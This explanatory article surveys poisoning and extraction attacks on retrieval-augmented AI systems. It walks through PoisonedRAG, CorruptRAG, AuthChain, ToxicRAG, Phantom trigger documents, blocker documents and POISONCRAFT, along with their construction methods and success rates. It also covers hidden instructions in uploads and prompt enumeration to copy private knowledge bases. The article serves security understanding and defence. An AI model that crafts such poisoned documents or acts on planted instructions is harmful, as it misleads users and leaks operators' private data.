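# Poisoned uploads and repeated probing in retrieval-augmented AI systems

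## How does a retrieval-augmented system work, and where can an outsider reach it?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches passages relevant to a question from a document collection, called the knowledge base, and gives them to a language model along with the question. A language model by itself has no access to a company's private files or to anything written after its training, and it sometimes invents facts. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) names outdated knowledge and invented facts as the limitations that RAG is meant to reduce.

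When a retrieval-augmented system answers a question, text written by other people can enter the model's input, and the operator's private text can appear in the answer. An outsider can add a poisoned document, written so that the system will retrieve it and change what it says or does as a result. Anyone who can ask the system questions can also try to extract the private text. Sending many systematically varied questions to map or copy what a system holds is called prompt enumeration.

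### From an uploaded file to an answer

An imaginary shop sells headphones. Its support assistant draws on policy pages, internal notes and closed support tickets. A customer opens a ticket and attaches a two-page PDF about a return that went wrong.

The shop's software first extracts the plain text from the PDF, which discards the layout and some of the cues that would make a person suspicious. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, gives an example in *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* (2025). A job applicant adds an instruction to recommend them to their résumé, in white text on a white background. The recruiter can't see the instruction, but the software extracts it and passes it on.

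Next, the software cuts the text into chunks, which it stores and fetches as single units. The customer's PDF might yield five or six chunks of a few paragraphs each. A separate model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The software then writes each chunk, its embedding and labels such as title and date into an index, often a vector database. The customer's PDF is now part of the knowledge base.

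Some days later a member of staff asks the assistant how long buyers have to return opened headphones. The system embeds the question too. The retriever, the component that ranks chunks against a question, returns the best k of them (the top k). A common measure for the ranking is cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q is the question's embedding and d is the chunk's. The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Dividing by the lengths of both vectors means that only their directions affect the score. The score is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

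In an example with two numbers per embedding, the question is (1, 0), k is 2, and the knowledge base holds three one-chunk documents. Each embedding is a vector of length 1, so the score is the sum of the products of matching numbers. Document A, with embedding (0.8, 0.6), scores 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8.

| Document | Embedding | Score for question (1, 0) | Score for question (0, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
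| A, the returns policy | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| B, the customer's PDF | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| C, a note on warehouse shifts | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

The retriever fetches A and B, with scores of 0.8 and 0.6. A stranger's text has therefore reached the model without any trickery, just because it was about returns. The formula does not account for who wrote a chunk or whether it is true. If the customer had worded the PDF so that its embedding was (0.96, 0.28), it would have scored 0.96 and ranked above the shop's own policy.

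The last column shows the same arithmetic for an asker's second question, which points along (0, 1) and fetches C and B. After two questions, all three documents have passed through the model's input, including a staff note that no customer should see. Extraction attacks exploit the fact that different questions can fetch different documents under top-k retrieval. They use prompt enumeration to rebuild the knowledge base from the answers, although real collections are far larger and real models do not always repeat what they receive.

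Finally, the system assembles the prompt. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) illustrate this step with a financial assistant in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A user has asked about a company's net income and now wants its operating cash flow. The model's input contains the operator's standing instruction to be helpful and brief, the earlier exchange, the new question, and two financial documents the system has just fetched. The model receives all of this as one stretch of text, with no separate channels for data and instructions. Vassilev and colleagues compare this flaw to the one behind decades of SQL injection, in which attackers type database commands into a form field. If a fetched chunk contains an instruction, the model may follow it as though its user or operator had given it, which is called indirect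 prompt injection.

The model then writes its answer, and the system delivers it, perhaps with citations. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides this process into six stages: external sources, ingestion and indexing, retrieval and reranking (a second, finer sort of the candidates), assembly of the context, generation, and the response. It covers 135 works on RAG security published up to April 2026, 64 of them mainly about attacks. In 42 of those 64, the attacker starts by planting content before retrieval. Another 16 are about extracting private knowledge, five about tampering with the query, the ranking or the retriever itself, and one about the effect of retrieved text once it is in the prompt. Most research on attacks therefore concerns the two ends of the pipeline, where outsiders have the easiest access.

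### Where outsiders can write

The support ticket is one of many entry points. *ATLAS* (2020, last revised in July 2026), a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems from the American non-profit MITRE, treats any public-facing application that accepts text as a possible target. Its examples are email, shared drives such as OneDrive and Google Drive, and ticketing systems such as Jira. Instructions inside a screenshot or an invoice can also enter through software that reads text from images.

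Outsiders can reach a retrieval-augmented system through company wikis and code repositories that contractors, partners or the public can edit. If an assistant searches the web, they can reach it by writing on a public page. Some operators also take in data from outside suppliers without checking it. OWASP lists unverified data providers as a source of poisoned data, along with insiders and users' own prompts.

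Outsiders can also reach a system through stored conversations, which are easier to overlook. Some assistants save past exchanges, or notes about them, and retrieve them later, so a user's question can add material to the store just as an upload can. Xu and colleagues describe three attacks on such memories (*AgentPoison*, *MemoryGraft* and *MINJA*) in which planted records affect what the system later retrieves, plans or does.

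An attacker still has to find out which of these places a given assistant indexes. According to MITRE, the attacker may learn this from public documentation or from source references in the assistant's answers.

### Where outsiders can ask

A public chatbot on a company's website takes questions from anyone. Paid interfaces require an account, but they let customers' programs send large numbers of questions automatically and at low cost. They may also return more than the answer. Vassilev and colleagues note that query access varies with how much control users have over the model's output settings and whether they can see the probabilities the model assigns to its words.

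Staff assistants are nominally closed to outsiders and usually hold the most confidential information. MITRE's *RAG Databases*, which describes the technique of prompting an assistant to retrieve from its knowledge base, warns that such a database can hold most of an organisation's internal documents. A contractor with a login or a thief with a stolen browser session can query the assistant.

When several customers' documents share one vector database, a customer without stolen credentials can ask a question that retrieves chunks of another customer's documents, unless the retriever checks permissions. OWASP gives this risk as an example. Vassilev and colleagues observe that when an operator supplies database rows or a PDF for the model to summarise in general terms, a user can sometimes get the full text just by asking for it.

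### Three attackers and three kinds of harm

A write-only attacker can put text where the system will index it but never sees the system's answers. The headphone customer is in this position if only staff use the assistant. The attacker therefore has to guess what people will ask and whether the planted text will rank above competing text. The victim is usually the person who asks an innocent question.

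An ask-only attacker can question the system but cannot add to its knowledge base. The attacker is the user, and the likely victims are the knowledge base's owner and the people whose records are in it.

An attacker who can both add text to the document store and query the system is in the strongest position. If the shop's public chatbot draws on closed tickets, a customer can file one, question the chatbot to see whether the text surfaced, and file a better one. In NIST's taxonomy, the ability to add text is "resource control" and the ability to query is "query access". The attacker's knowledge is a separate category. Most outsiders are black-box attackers, who see only the system's answers and not its models, settings or stored documents. But many embedding models are public, so an attacker who guesses the right one can test the ranking on their own computer before submitting anything.

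The harms follow the traditional security triad of integrity, availability and confidentiality:

- False answers. The system gives the attacker's version of a fact, recommends a fraudulent product or suppresses a source.
- Refused answers. The system declines or fails to answer legitimate questions. Vassilev and colleagues describe planted instructions that send the model off on a long task first, or that forbid it to use its search function.
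- Disclosed documents. Private text leaves the knowledge base, word for word or in paraphrase. A narrower leak is membership inference, working out from the answers whether a particular document is in the knowledge base at all.

Adding documents to the system leads most directly to false or refused answers, while asking it questions leads most directly to disclosure. But an attacker can also plant an instruction in a document to try to make the model send them a victim's private data. If the assistant can also take actions, such as sending email or running code, any of these harms can turn into an unsafe action.

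Experimenters measure the two routes differently. For planted documents, they usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the result the attacker wanted, though each study defines success in its own way. For extraction, they report an extraction rate, the share of the knowledge base that the attacker has recovered. This rate is hard to interpret without the query budget, which is the number of questions the attacker could or did send. Recovering 50% of the knowledge base with a hundred questions indicates a much leakier system than recovering the same share with a hundred thousand.

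Two defensive terms come from older work on privacy in machine learning. A canary token is a meaningless marker that the defender places in fetched text. If the marker appears in an answer, that is a sign that the system copied the text. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit, called epsilon, on how much any one record can change what an observer sees. A smaller epsilon means the answers can reveal less about any single document.

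### How this differs from poisoning training data

"Data poisoning" more often means tampering with the text a model is trained on. An attacker might buy expired web domains that a published training set still lists and put new content on them. The tampered text then has to get past the developer's filters, and it has no effect until someone trains a model on it and deploys that model. Its influence is spread through the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Removing it means retraining, from scratch or from an earlier saved state, or using approximate "unlearning" methods with weaker guarantees. Vassilev and colleagues warn that this kind of poisoning can persist through later safety training.

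A poisoned document in a knowledge base does not change the model's weights. It works only while it is in the model's input, so it affects only questions for which it ranks among the top k results. It can take effect as soon as the system indexes it, which may be minutes after the upload. Deleting it can end the attack without retraining.

Deleting a poisoned document removes its content only if the operator can find the document and delete it from the index, along with the original file and any duplicates. If the assistant has already saved a tainted answer to a memory it later retrieves from, the content remains after the document is deleted. Removal is also harder with a technique MITRE lists as False RAG Entry Injection, in which the attacker writes part of an ordinary document so that the model mistakes it for a separate search result, perhaps with an invented title, author and date.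 An administrator who searches for that apparent source won't find an entry to delete, because the text is inside another document.

### How the official lists classify these risks

The three best-known public schemes classify these attacks differently, so one poisoned ticket can carry several labels. OWASP's 2025 list of ten risks for language-model applications sorts them mainly by weak point. Its eighth entry, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, is written for RAG and covers both routes: poisoned data, leaks through poor access control, leaks between customers, and the recovery of source text from stored embeddings. A separate entry for data and model poisoning also mentions embedding data, and hidden instructions fall under the first entry, prompt injection.

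OWASP (2026) issued a new edition of that list on August 3, 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* shows prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure still at the top, data and model poisoning fifth, and vector and embedding weaknesses down to ninth. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains that all ten categories remain, but "system prompt leakage" has become "hidden context exposure" and now covers any context not meant for the user that an attacker can read back. That wording seems to include fetched chunks as well.

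MITRE's ATLAS sorts attacks by what the attacker does. It lists these as separate techniques: finding out what a system indexes, writing text that will rank well, placing that text (RAG Poisoning), and drawing out private data by prompting (LLM Data Leakage). MITRE grades the maturity of all four as "Demonstrated". It gives the higher grade "Realized" to jailbreaking, the use of prompts to get round a model's restrictions.

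NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks by the attacker's goal and capabilities. It separates knowledge-base poisoning from training-data poisoning and places it under indirect prompt injection. It classes asking the model to reveal retrieved text as a direct prompting attack. Placing knowledge-base poisoning under prompt injection is a little awkward, because a poisoned document need not contain any instruction. A false statement can be enough if the retriever ranks it highly and the model relies on it. MITRE's definition of RAG Poisoning covers both false information and hidden instructions.

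## How can an uploaded document decide the answer to a question?

An uploaded document determines the answer to a question when the retriever fetches it for that question and the model repeats the document's claims. An early attack on embedding-based search only got documents fetched.

Zhong, Huang and colleagues published that attack in 2023 as *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*. It targets dense retrievers, which rank passages by comparing embeddings instead of matching keywords. According to *RevPRAG* (2024), a paper on detecting poisoned answers, the attack changes individual tokens (words or pieces of words) in a passage to make it more similar to a set of training questions. A passage that is similar to many questions can appear in searches on unrelated topics. The attacker needs the retriever's internal parameters to choose the changes, and the resulting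 passage is a meaningless string of characters.

Gibberish can spoil search results, but it contains no false claim for a language model to repeat. Zou and colleagues ran the published code against a RAG system built on Google's PaLM 2 model. The planted gibberish passages made up 97–100% of the top five results, but the system gave the attacker's chosen answer to only 1–3% of the questions.

### The two conditions behind PoisonedRAG

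PoisonedRAG, which Zou and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, aims at one question at a time. The attacker picks a target question, Q, and a false answer, R. In the headphone shop, Q might be how long buyers have to return opened headphones, and R might be 90 days when the real policy allows 14. The attacker then needs a text, P, that meets two conditions:

- Retrieval condition: P is among the k passages in the knowledge base whose embeddings are most similar to that of Q.
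- Generation condition: the model answers R when it receives Q with P as its only passage.

Testing P on its own is a shortcut. The attacker can't see which other passages the system will fetch, but a text that produces R on its own is more likely to produce it alongside other passages.

A planted passage must be retrieved and must also lead the model to the false answer, and text that meets one condition can fail the other. A copy of the question matches it closely but contains no answer. When Zou and colleagues planted five such copies, the copies filled the top five search results, but the attack succeeded for only 2–6% of questions. They also planted false passages without the question attached. On one set of questions, these passages took 48% of the top five places and succeeded 69% of the time. On another, they took 36% and succeeded 57% of the time. On a third, they took 99% and always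 succeeded, so attaching the question was unnecessary there.

### How the attacker builds the text

PoisonedRAG splits the work between two pieces of text, S and I, and joins them: P = S + I.

To create I, the piece that contains the claim, the attacker has a language model write a passage of about 30 words that supports R. The attacker then gives a model that passage along with Q and checks whether it answers R. If it doesn't, the attacker generates another passage, up to a limit of 50 attempts. In the experiments, GPT-4 wrote the passages, and one to three queries per text were enough on average. The attacker's model can differ from the one in the victim's system.

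The piece S gets the uploaded document retrieved. In the black-box version, S is an exact copy of the target question, because no other text would match the question more closely. This version requires no access to the retriever, the victim's model or the stored documents.

In the white-box version the attacker has the retriever's parameters. That is realistic for systems that use a public retriever, as Nvidia's ChatRTX does by default. The attacker starts from the question and swaps tokens to find

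S* = the S that maximises sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(S + I))

Here f_Q turns a question into an embedding, f_T does the same for a passage, and sim is the similarity between the two embeddings. The HotFlip method chooses the swaps using the retriever's gradients, which indicate how a small change would move the score. This takes about 26 seconds per text.

### What five planted texts achieved

Zou and colleagues used three standard question sets, each with its own knowledge base. Natural Questions (NQ) and HotpotQA draw on Wikipedia, and many HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one article. MS-MARCO draws on web pages collected through Bing. The researchers took 100 questions with short factual answers from each set and planted five texts per question. Contriever, a public retriever, fetched the top five passages for each question.

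They tested eight models: PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 2 and three of Vicuna. The table gives the lowest and highest attack success rates among them.

| Question set | Honest passages in the knowledge base | Correct answers without attack (PaLM 2) | Black-box success | White-box success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NQ | 2,681,468 | 70% | 88–97% | 94–99% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 80% | 93–99% | 91–99% |
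| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 83% | 89–96% | 74–93% |

With GPT-4, the black-box attack succeeded for 97%, 93% and 92% of questions on the three sets. Giving the attacker access to the retriever helped less than one might expect, and sometimes lowered the success rate. Zou and colleagues suspect that the token swaps slightly damage the meaning of the text, and that placing the intact question before the claim also helps steer the model.

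They counted a success whenever the false answer appeared anywhere in the output. This can overcount, since a model might mention a false answer only to reject it. When they read the NQ answers themselves, the black-box success rate fell slightly, from 97% to 92% for GPT-4 and from 92% to 87% for GPT-3.5.

More elaborate systems resisted attack somewhat better. Self-RAG trains the model to decide when to use fetched text and to criticise its own output, and CRAG adds a component that grades the fetched passages. The black-box attack still succeeded on 73–87% of questions against these two systems. Against an agent that searches in several steps, it succeeded on 72% of questions from NQ, 58% from HotpotQA and 52% from MS-MARCO.

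### Why millions of honest passages offer little protection

A planted text competes only with the few passages closest to the question it targets, so five planted texts can affect the answer even though they make up only about 0.0002% of a collection of 2.7 million.

In the headphone example, the retriever returned A and B for the question (1, 0), with k set to 2. Suppose the attacker adds a document P with the embedding (0.96, 0.28), which scores 0.96.

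| Document | Embedding | Score for question (1, 0) | Score for question (0, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P, the planted document | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| A, the returns policy | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| B, the customer's PDF | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| C, a note on warehouse shifts | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

P and A now fill the top two, and B drops out. The shop could add a million unrelated documents, and the model would still receive P and A as long as each new document scored below 0.8. A second planted document at (0.936, 0.352) would score 0.936 and push out A as well, so the model would receive only planted documents. For the same reason, PoisonedRAG plants five texts when the system retrieves the top five.

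For the question (0, 1), P comes last and has no effect, so a targeted attack is hard to notice by sampling the assistant's answers to other questions. When Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 questions they had not targeted, the black-box texts appeared in the results for 0.3% of them and changed none of the answers.

A poisoned document may compete with very few legitimate passages. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) drew 100 questions from each of the same sets and kept only the passages that the benchmarks label as relevant to them. That left 115–127 passages for NQ and 200 for HotpotQA, or one or two per question. Other passages on nearby topics may also rank well, but many won't state a competing answer.

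The attack worked about as well on a larger collection. Zou and colleagues repeated it on a 2018 copy of the whole English Wikipedia, split into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words. The black-box version succeeded on 95% of the NQ questions, 100% of the HotpotQA questions and 94% of the MS-MARCO questions.

Raising k, the number of passages retrieved, to 50 had a larger effect. The five planted texts then made up about a tenth of what the model read, and the black-box attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell from 99% to 41%. That is still high for a tenth of the text, and planting more texts raised it again.

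The attack succeeded more often in a more recent test with 50 fetched passages. In *TRIS*, Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) attacked an unprotected system running GPT-3.5-turbo as part of testing a filter. With five planted passages per question, the attack succeeded on 67% of NQ questions, 87% of HotpotQA questions and 64% of MS-MARCO questions. They used a different model from the earlier test's PaLM 2 and only a subset of Wikipedia, so the gap between 41% and 87% has no single clear cause. Still, defenders can't rely on a larger k to dilute the poison.

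### From five documents to one

Five similar tickets about opened headphones from one customer are more conspicuous than a single ticket, and some systems may let an outsider add text only once. PoisonedRAG is much less effective with a single planted text, because up to four legitimate passages appear alongside it. Later attacks try to make one document outweigh those passages.

#### CorruptRAG

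Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed CorruptRAG in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. As Lu and colleagues describe it, the planted document labels the correct answer as outdated and presents the attacker's answer as current. The AS variant uses a fixed template, and the AK variant has a language model rewrite that template so the text looks less formulaic.

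When Lu and colleagues re-ran both variants against Llama-3-8B, the rewrite raised the success rate from 47% with AS to 73% with AK on NQ questions, and from 28% to 58% on MS-MARCO. AK's documents did not reach the top five more often, so the gain probably came from how the model handled the text.

#### AuthChain

Questions that need several linked facts are harder to attack with one document. Suppose an employee asks who designed the headphones that the shop recalled in March. A recall notice gives the product's name, and a separate page gives its designer. A planted document that gives only a false designer's name matches half of the question.

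Chang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *One Shot Dominance*, designed AuthChain for such cases. A language model first extracts the question's intent, the people or things mentioned, and the relations between them. It then writes a passage supporting the false answer, and a second prompt has a model check that the passage includes every extracted element and relation. If anything is missing, the model revises the passage, which takes 1.3 rounds on average. The finished passage is a self-contained chain of evidence. In the shop example, one document would name the recall, the product and the false designer, while each genuine page covers only part of the question. AuthChain then adds a recent date and an endorsement attributed to a relevant institution, to counter what the answering model learned in training.

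Chang and colleagues tested AuthChain on the full knowledge bases, planting one document per question and using Contriever to retrieve the top five passages. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3-0324. Averaged over the six models, AuthChain succeeded for 87.0% of questions on HotpotQA, 81.5% on MS-MARCO and 77.8% on NQ. PoisonedRAG, also limited to one text per question, succeeded for 25% to 69% of questions, depending on the model and dataset. Almost all of its texts reached the top five, so its failures came mainly from the generation condition, meaning that the retrieved text did not lead the model to give the attacker's answer.

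The chain of evidence and the endorsement worked best together. For GPT-4o on MS-MARCO, the chain alone succeeded on 54% of questions, the endorsement alone on 47%, and the combination on 84%.

The attack succeeded less often when the target question came at the end of a conversation. After three rounds of related dialogue, GPT-3.5 gave the false answer to 61% of HotpotQA questions, down from 90%, and to 57% of NQ questions, down from 74%. Chang and colleagues suggest that the earlier turns may have supplied evidence for the correct answer. They acknowledge that they tested only factual questions, mostly over public sources such as Wikipedia. Private collections with strict access controls or checks on new content remain untested.

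#### ToxicRAG

Lu and colleagues published ToxicRAG in September 2026. Its document presents a new answer as a revision of the accepted one. It states the accepted answer, describes invented events that overturn it, and attributes the new answer to a list of authorities, 15 by default. One example concerns the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*, in which Greg Wise played Willoughby. The planted passage states that older cast lists name Wise, but claims that newly catalogued studio contracts correct the record and that film archives now credit Hugh Grant.

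The attacker's model tests the draft, which should be at most about 220 words long, and revises it up to twice if the draft doesn't produce the false answer. Lu and colleagues used four models (Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) to compare the finished documents with the earlier attacks, allowing each attack one document per question. The table shows the range across the models.

| Attack, one document per question | NQ | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
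| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PoisonedRAG | 30–46% | 22–46% | 34–43% |
| CorruptRAG, template (AS) | 47–58% | 39–49% | 28–45% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten (AK) | 73–77% | 55–63% | 58–62% |
| AuthChain | 80–83% | 67–70% | 53–61% |
| ToxicRAG | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

These figures are weak evidence about retrieval from a large collection. The NQ index held only 115–127 honest passages, to which the experimenters added 100 planted documents, one for each question. They counted a retrieval hit whenever any planted document appeared in the top five, even one written for a different question. ToxicRAG scored 100% on NQ by that measure, but five passages drawn at random from such an index would include at least one planted document about 95% of the time. Planted documents filled 45–47% of the top-five places on NQ for all five attacks, about what chance would give.

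The MS-MARCO results are more informative because that index held 9,139 clean passages. A planted ToxicRAG document reached the top five search results for 66% of questions, and the attack succeeded for 61–63%. PoisonedRAG's documents reached the top five for 88% of questions, but that attack succeeded for only 34–43%. Although ToxicRAG's documents were retrieved less often, the model nearly always gave their claim as its answer when they were.

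The ranking of the best attacks is less certain. Each figure comes from one run of 100 questions, and the different attacks may have faced different samples of questions. ToxicRAG leads its strongest rival by at most 11 percentage points, but the paper's own results for ToxicRAG vary by similar or larger amounts. It reports two results for what appears to be the same set-up (Llama-3-8B with the same retriever and k of 5), and they differ by 17 points on NQ (88% and 71%) and 10 points on HotpotQA (80% and 70%). ToxicRAG's lead over one-text PoisonedRAG is large enough to remain despite such variation, but its lead over AuthChain may not be.

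Lu and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They restrict their conclusions to small models, sampled collections and a simple question-answering prompt, and they tested no defences.

All four attacks assume that the attacker knows the target question, though not necessarily its exact wording. When Chang and colleagues paraphrased the questions, AuthChain's success rate changed by no more than six points for any model. An attacker who can't predict the question needs a different attack design.

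### Why models adopt the planted claim

The prompt in a basic RAG system instructs the model to answer from the passages it receives. This is necessary because a model that ignored passages whenever they contradicted its training would be useless for questions about a returns policy that changed last week.

False updates exploit this because a fabricated announcement with a recent date looks much like a genuine one. CorruptRAG, AuthChain and ToxicRAG all use some version of this trick, and the model cannot verify the announcement from the prompt alone.

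The attack also succeeds more often when more of the retrieved passages are planted. In PoisonedRAG, Zou and colleagues varied how many of the five retrieved passages were planted, and the success rate was very high once more than three were. When few were planted, the model could still answer some questions from the genuine text. The paper's headline results therefore describe a model that had hardly any genuine text to read.

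However, the majority of documents doesn't always determine the answer. Chang and colleagues mixed honest documents with false ones written by GPT-4. Even when three-quarters of the documents were false, GPT-4o answered 79.7% of the questions correctly. Rewriting the honest documents as complete chains of evidence raised its accuracy to 88.2% and GPT-3.5's from 60.7% to 75.7%. A document that covers the whole question seems to influence the answer more, whether or not it is true, so honest publishers can use the same technique.

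None of these experiments examined the models' internal workings. Lu and colleagues caution that their results do not establish why a model chooses one claim over another.

### Do stronger models resist better?

They seem to resist crude falsehoods better. The advantage shrinks or disappears when the attacker writes a more careful document.

Chang and colleagues ran the most direct test. They selected 118 HotpotQA questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without retrieval, and assumed that GPT-4 and GPT-4o knew the answers too. They altered the correct answer in authentic documents and mixed the altered versions with correct ones. In a second version of the test, the altered documents also carried AuthChain's endorsements and dates. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

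| Model | Half the documents correct: plain falsehood | Half correct: with authority cues | Three-quarters correct: plain falsehood | Three-quarters correct: with authority cues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 37.6% | 71.7% | 7.6% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4 | 41.1% | 55.4% | 16.8% | 42.9% |
| GPT-4o | 17.9% | 55.5% | 2.5% | 46.1% |

When three-quarters of the documents were correct and the rest simply stated a falsehood, GPT-4o's error rate was 2.5%. Adding an invented endorsement and a recent date to the false documents raised it to 46.1%, about the same as GPT-3.5's, on questions GPT-4o could probably have answered correctly without the documents.

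The full attacks followed a similar pattern. One-text PoisonedRAG succeeded less often against GPT-4o than against GPT-3.5 on every set, with its success rate falling from 47% to 25% on MS-MARCO. AuthChain did slightly worse against GPT-4o than against GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA (88% vs. 90%) but better on MS-MARCO (84% vs. 74%) and NQ (81% vs. 74%). It also succeeded slightly more often against the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 than against the 8-billion-parameter version on all three sets.

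These tests leave out the strongest models now in use. The newest models Chang and colleagues tested were GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model from March 2025, and the two September 2026 papers used small open models and GPT-3.5-turbo. Newer models may be better at spotting an invented archive or a suspiciously convenient correction. But if the shop really extended its returns period to 90 days last week, a good assistant should accept the new document over its earlier information. The assistant can't work out through better reasoning alone whether the uploader had the authority to change the policy.

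## Does poisoning work when the question is unknown and the pipeline is realistic?

Poisoning can succeed even when the attacker can't predict what users will ask. In most of these experiments, though, the attacker had a copy of the retriever, and in one the attacker planted thousands of documents. Chunking, users' own wording and keyword search all weaken attacks that ignore them, but attackers who plan for them regain much of the lost effectiveness.

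### Waiting for a chosen word

People might ask the headphone shop's assistant about a particular brand in hundreds of ways, but nearly all of their questions will contain the brand's name. *Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that exploits this. The attacker picks a trigger, such as the name of a company or a person, and plants one document that the retriever should fetch only when the trigger appears in a question, regardless of how the rest of the question is worded.

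The obvious method is to fill a document with the trigger, repeated many times. Chaudhari and colleagues tried this, and the document never reached the top k. They searched for a better text instead. They took n ordinary questions, q_1 to q_n, and made a second version of each by adding the trigger t. They then looked for a passage P that minimises

L = (1/n) Σ [ sim(P, q_i) − sim(P, q_i + t) ]

If P has a similarity of 0.3 to an ordinary question and 0.7 to the version with the trigger, that question contributes −0.4. The attacker swaps tokens in P to widen the gap, using the same HotFlip method as the white-box version of PoisonedRAG. A wide gap does not guarantee P a place in the top k.

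A second string in the document pushes the model to carry out the attacker's command. The commands included declining to answer, disparaging the subject of the question and insulting the user. The attacker needs the parameters of a retriever and a language model to tune both strings, but the finished documents also worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose parameters are secret. Chaudhari and colleagues then attacked Nvidia's Chat with RTX (now called ChatRTX) without knowing how Nvidia had built it. They got it to give biased opinions and reveal retrieved passages. The program indexes files on the user's own computer, so an attacker can send the planted document as an email attachment.

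BadRAG (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) also relies on trigger words that users type on their own. According to *POISONCRAFT* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the attacker has to know the topic of the questions and needs access to the knowledge base to choose those words. With AgentPoison, the attacker must insert the trigger into the user's question, which is harder still.

### Documents that stop an answer

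One of Phantom's goals is to make the assistant reply that it doesn't know. *Machine Against the RAG*, which Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov presented at USENIX Security in 2025, focuses on this kind of attack, called jamming. The planted text, called a blocker document, has to meet the same retrieval condition as a PoisonedRAG text, but its generation condition is that the model declines to answer, so the attacker doesn't need a believable false claim. The victim may not notice the attack, because a well-designed assistant also declines when its passages don't contain the answer, and the two refusals can look identical.

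Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, measured a related effect, in which planted text stops the system from answering correctly. They built a homepage for an invented academic and added text to its HTML that visitors couldn't see. A RAG system could answer 40 questions about the person after scraping the clean page, but only 2 of them after scraping the doctored one. Hu and colleagues present this as a way for website owners to punish unauthorised scraping, but an attacker who can edit a page could use the same method.

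### Matching questions that nobody predicted

Google's AI search once retrieved a prank Reddit post and suggested non-toxic glue to a user whose cheese wouldn't stick to a pizza. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Glue pizza and eat rocks*, tested whether an attacker could cause failures like this on purpose by uploading content. Their attacker knows the retriever, but not the users' questions, the stored documents or the model's parameters.

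They planted five documents, and the retriever fetched the top five passages. With no questions to match, they used documents from a sample knowledge base as stand-ins. They sorted the stand-ins into clusters with similar embeddings and wrote one planted document, P, for each cluster, swapping tokens to raise the average similarity

(1/|K|) Σ f_Q(D_i) · f_T(P)

where K is the set of stand-ins D_i. This is a plain dot product, without the cosine formula's division by the vectors' lengths, so a planted document with a long vector can score well on unrelated questions.

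In the headphone example, suppose the attacker's text has the embedding (3, 3). Its dot product with each of the two questions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), is 3. The shop's own documents score at most 1, so the planted text ranks first for both. Under cosine similarity it would score 0.71 on each question, ranking second on the first, behind the returns policy, and third on the other. Real embeddings may not be this long, but the example shows how one text can rank well for questions its author never saw.

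The rest of each document held a command and a garbled string meant to make the model follow it. Tan and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the system gave an unsafe response, such as a threat. Tuning this string and the retrieval string at the same time produced 5% success on the NQ knowledge base. Alternating between tuning one and tuning the other raised the rate to 77%.

The attack transferred poorly to some models. Tan and colleagues tuned the obedience string on two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B, and then tested the documents on other models.

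| Model answering the questions | Success, NQ | Success, MS-MARCO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna-13B | 58% | 57% |
| Llama-2-13B | 55% | 52% |
| GPT-3.5 | 29% | 28% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 26% | 23% |
| GPT-4 | 17% | 14% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 3% | 2% |

Claude 3 Haiku's 3% is good evidence that it ignored garbled commands to produce harmful text, but little evidence about whether it would believe a fluent false statement about a returns policy. Success also depended heavily on the retriever. In a separate comparison on NQ, it was above 80% with Contriever but about 20% with ANCE, another public retriever.

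#### A sample of likely questions

POISONCRAFT describes a less conspicuous attack, in which the assistant answers correctly and then recommends the attacker's website for further information. An operator who checks only whether answers are accurate won't notice it.

The attacker starts with a separate sample of questions like those that users will ask. For the headphone shop, these might come from a public forum. Shao and colleagues sorted their sample into 14 topics and divided the planted documents among the topics in proportion:

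B_j = n × p × |S_j| / |S|

Here n is the number of documents in the knowledge base, p is the poisoning rate, and |S_j| / |S| is the share of sample questions on topic j. On NQ, a poisoning rate of 0.5% allows about 13,400 planted documents. Music accounts for 32 of the 690 sample questions, so about 620 of the planted documents target music.

Each document opens with a recommendation of the website, followed by the ten most common words in the sample, and ends with a string of 50 to 85 tokens tuned to raise the document's similarity to batches of sample questions. Without the tuned string, the documents almost never appeared in the results.

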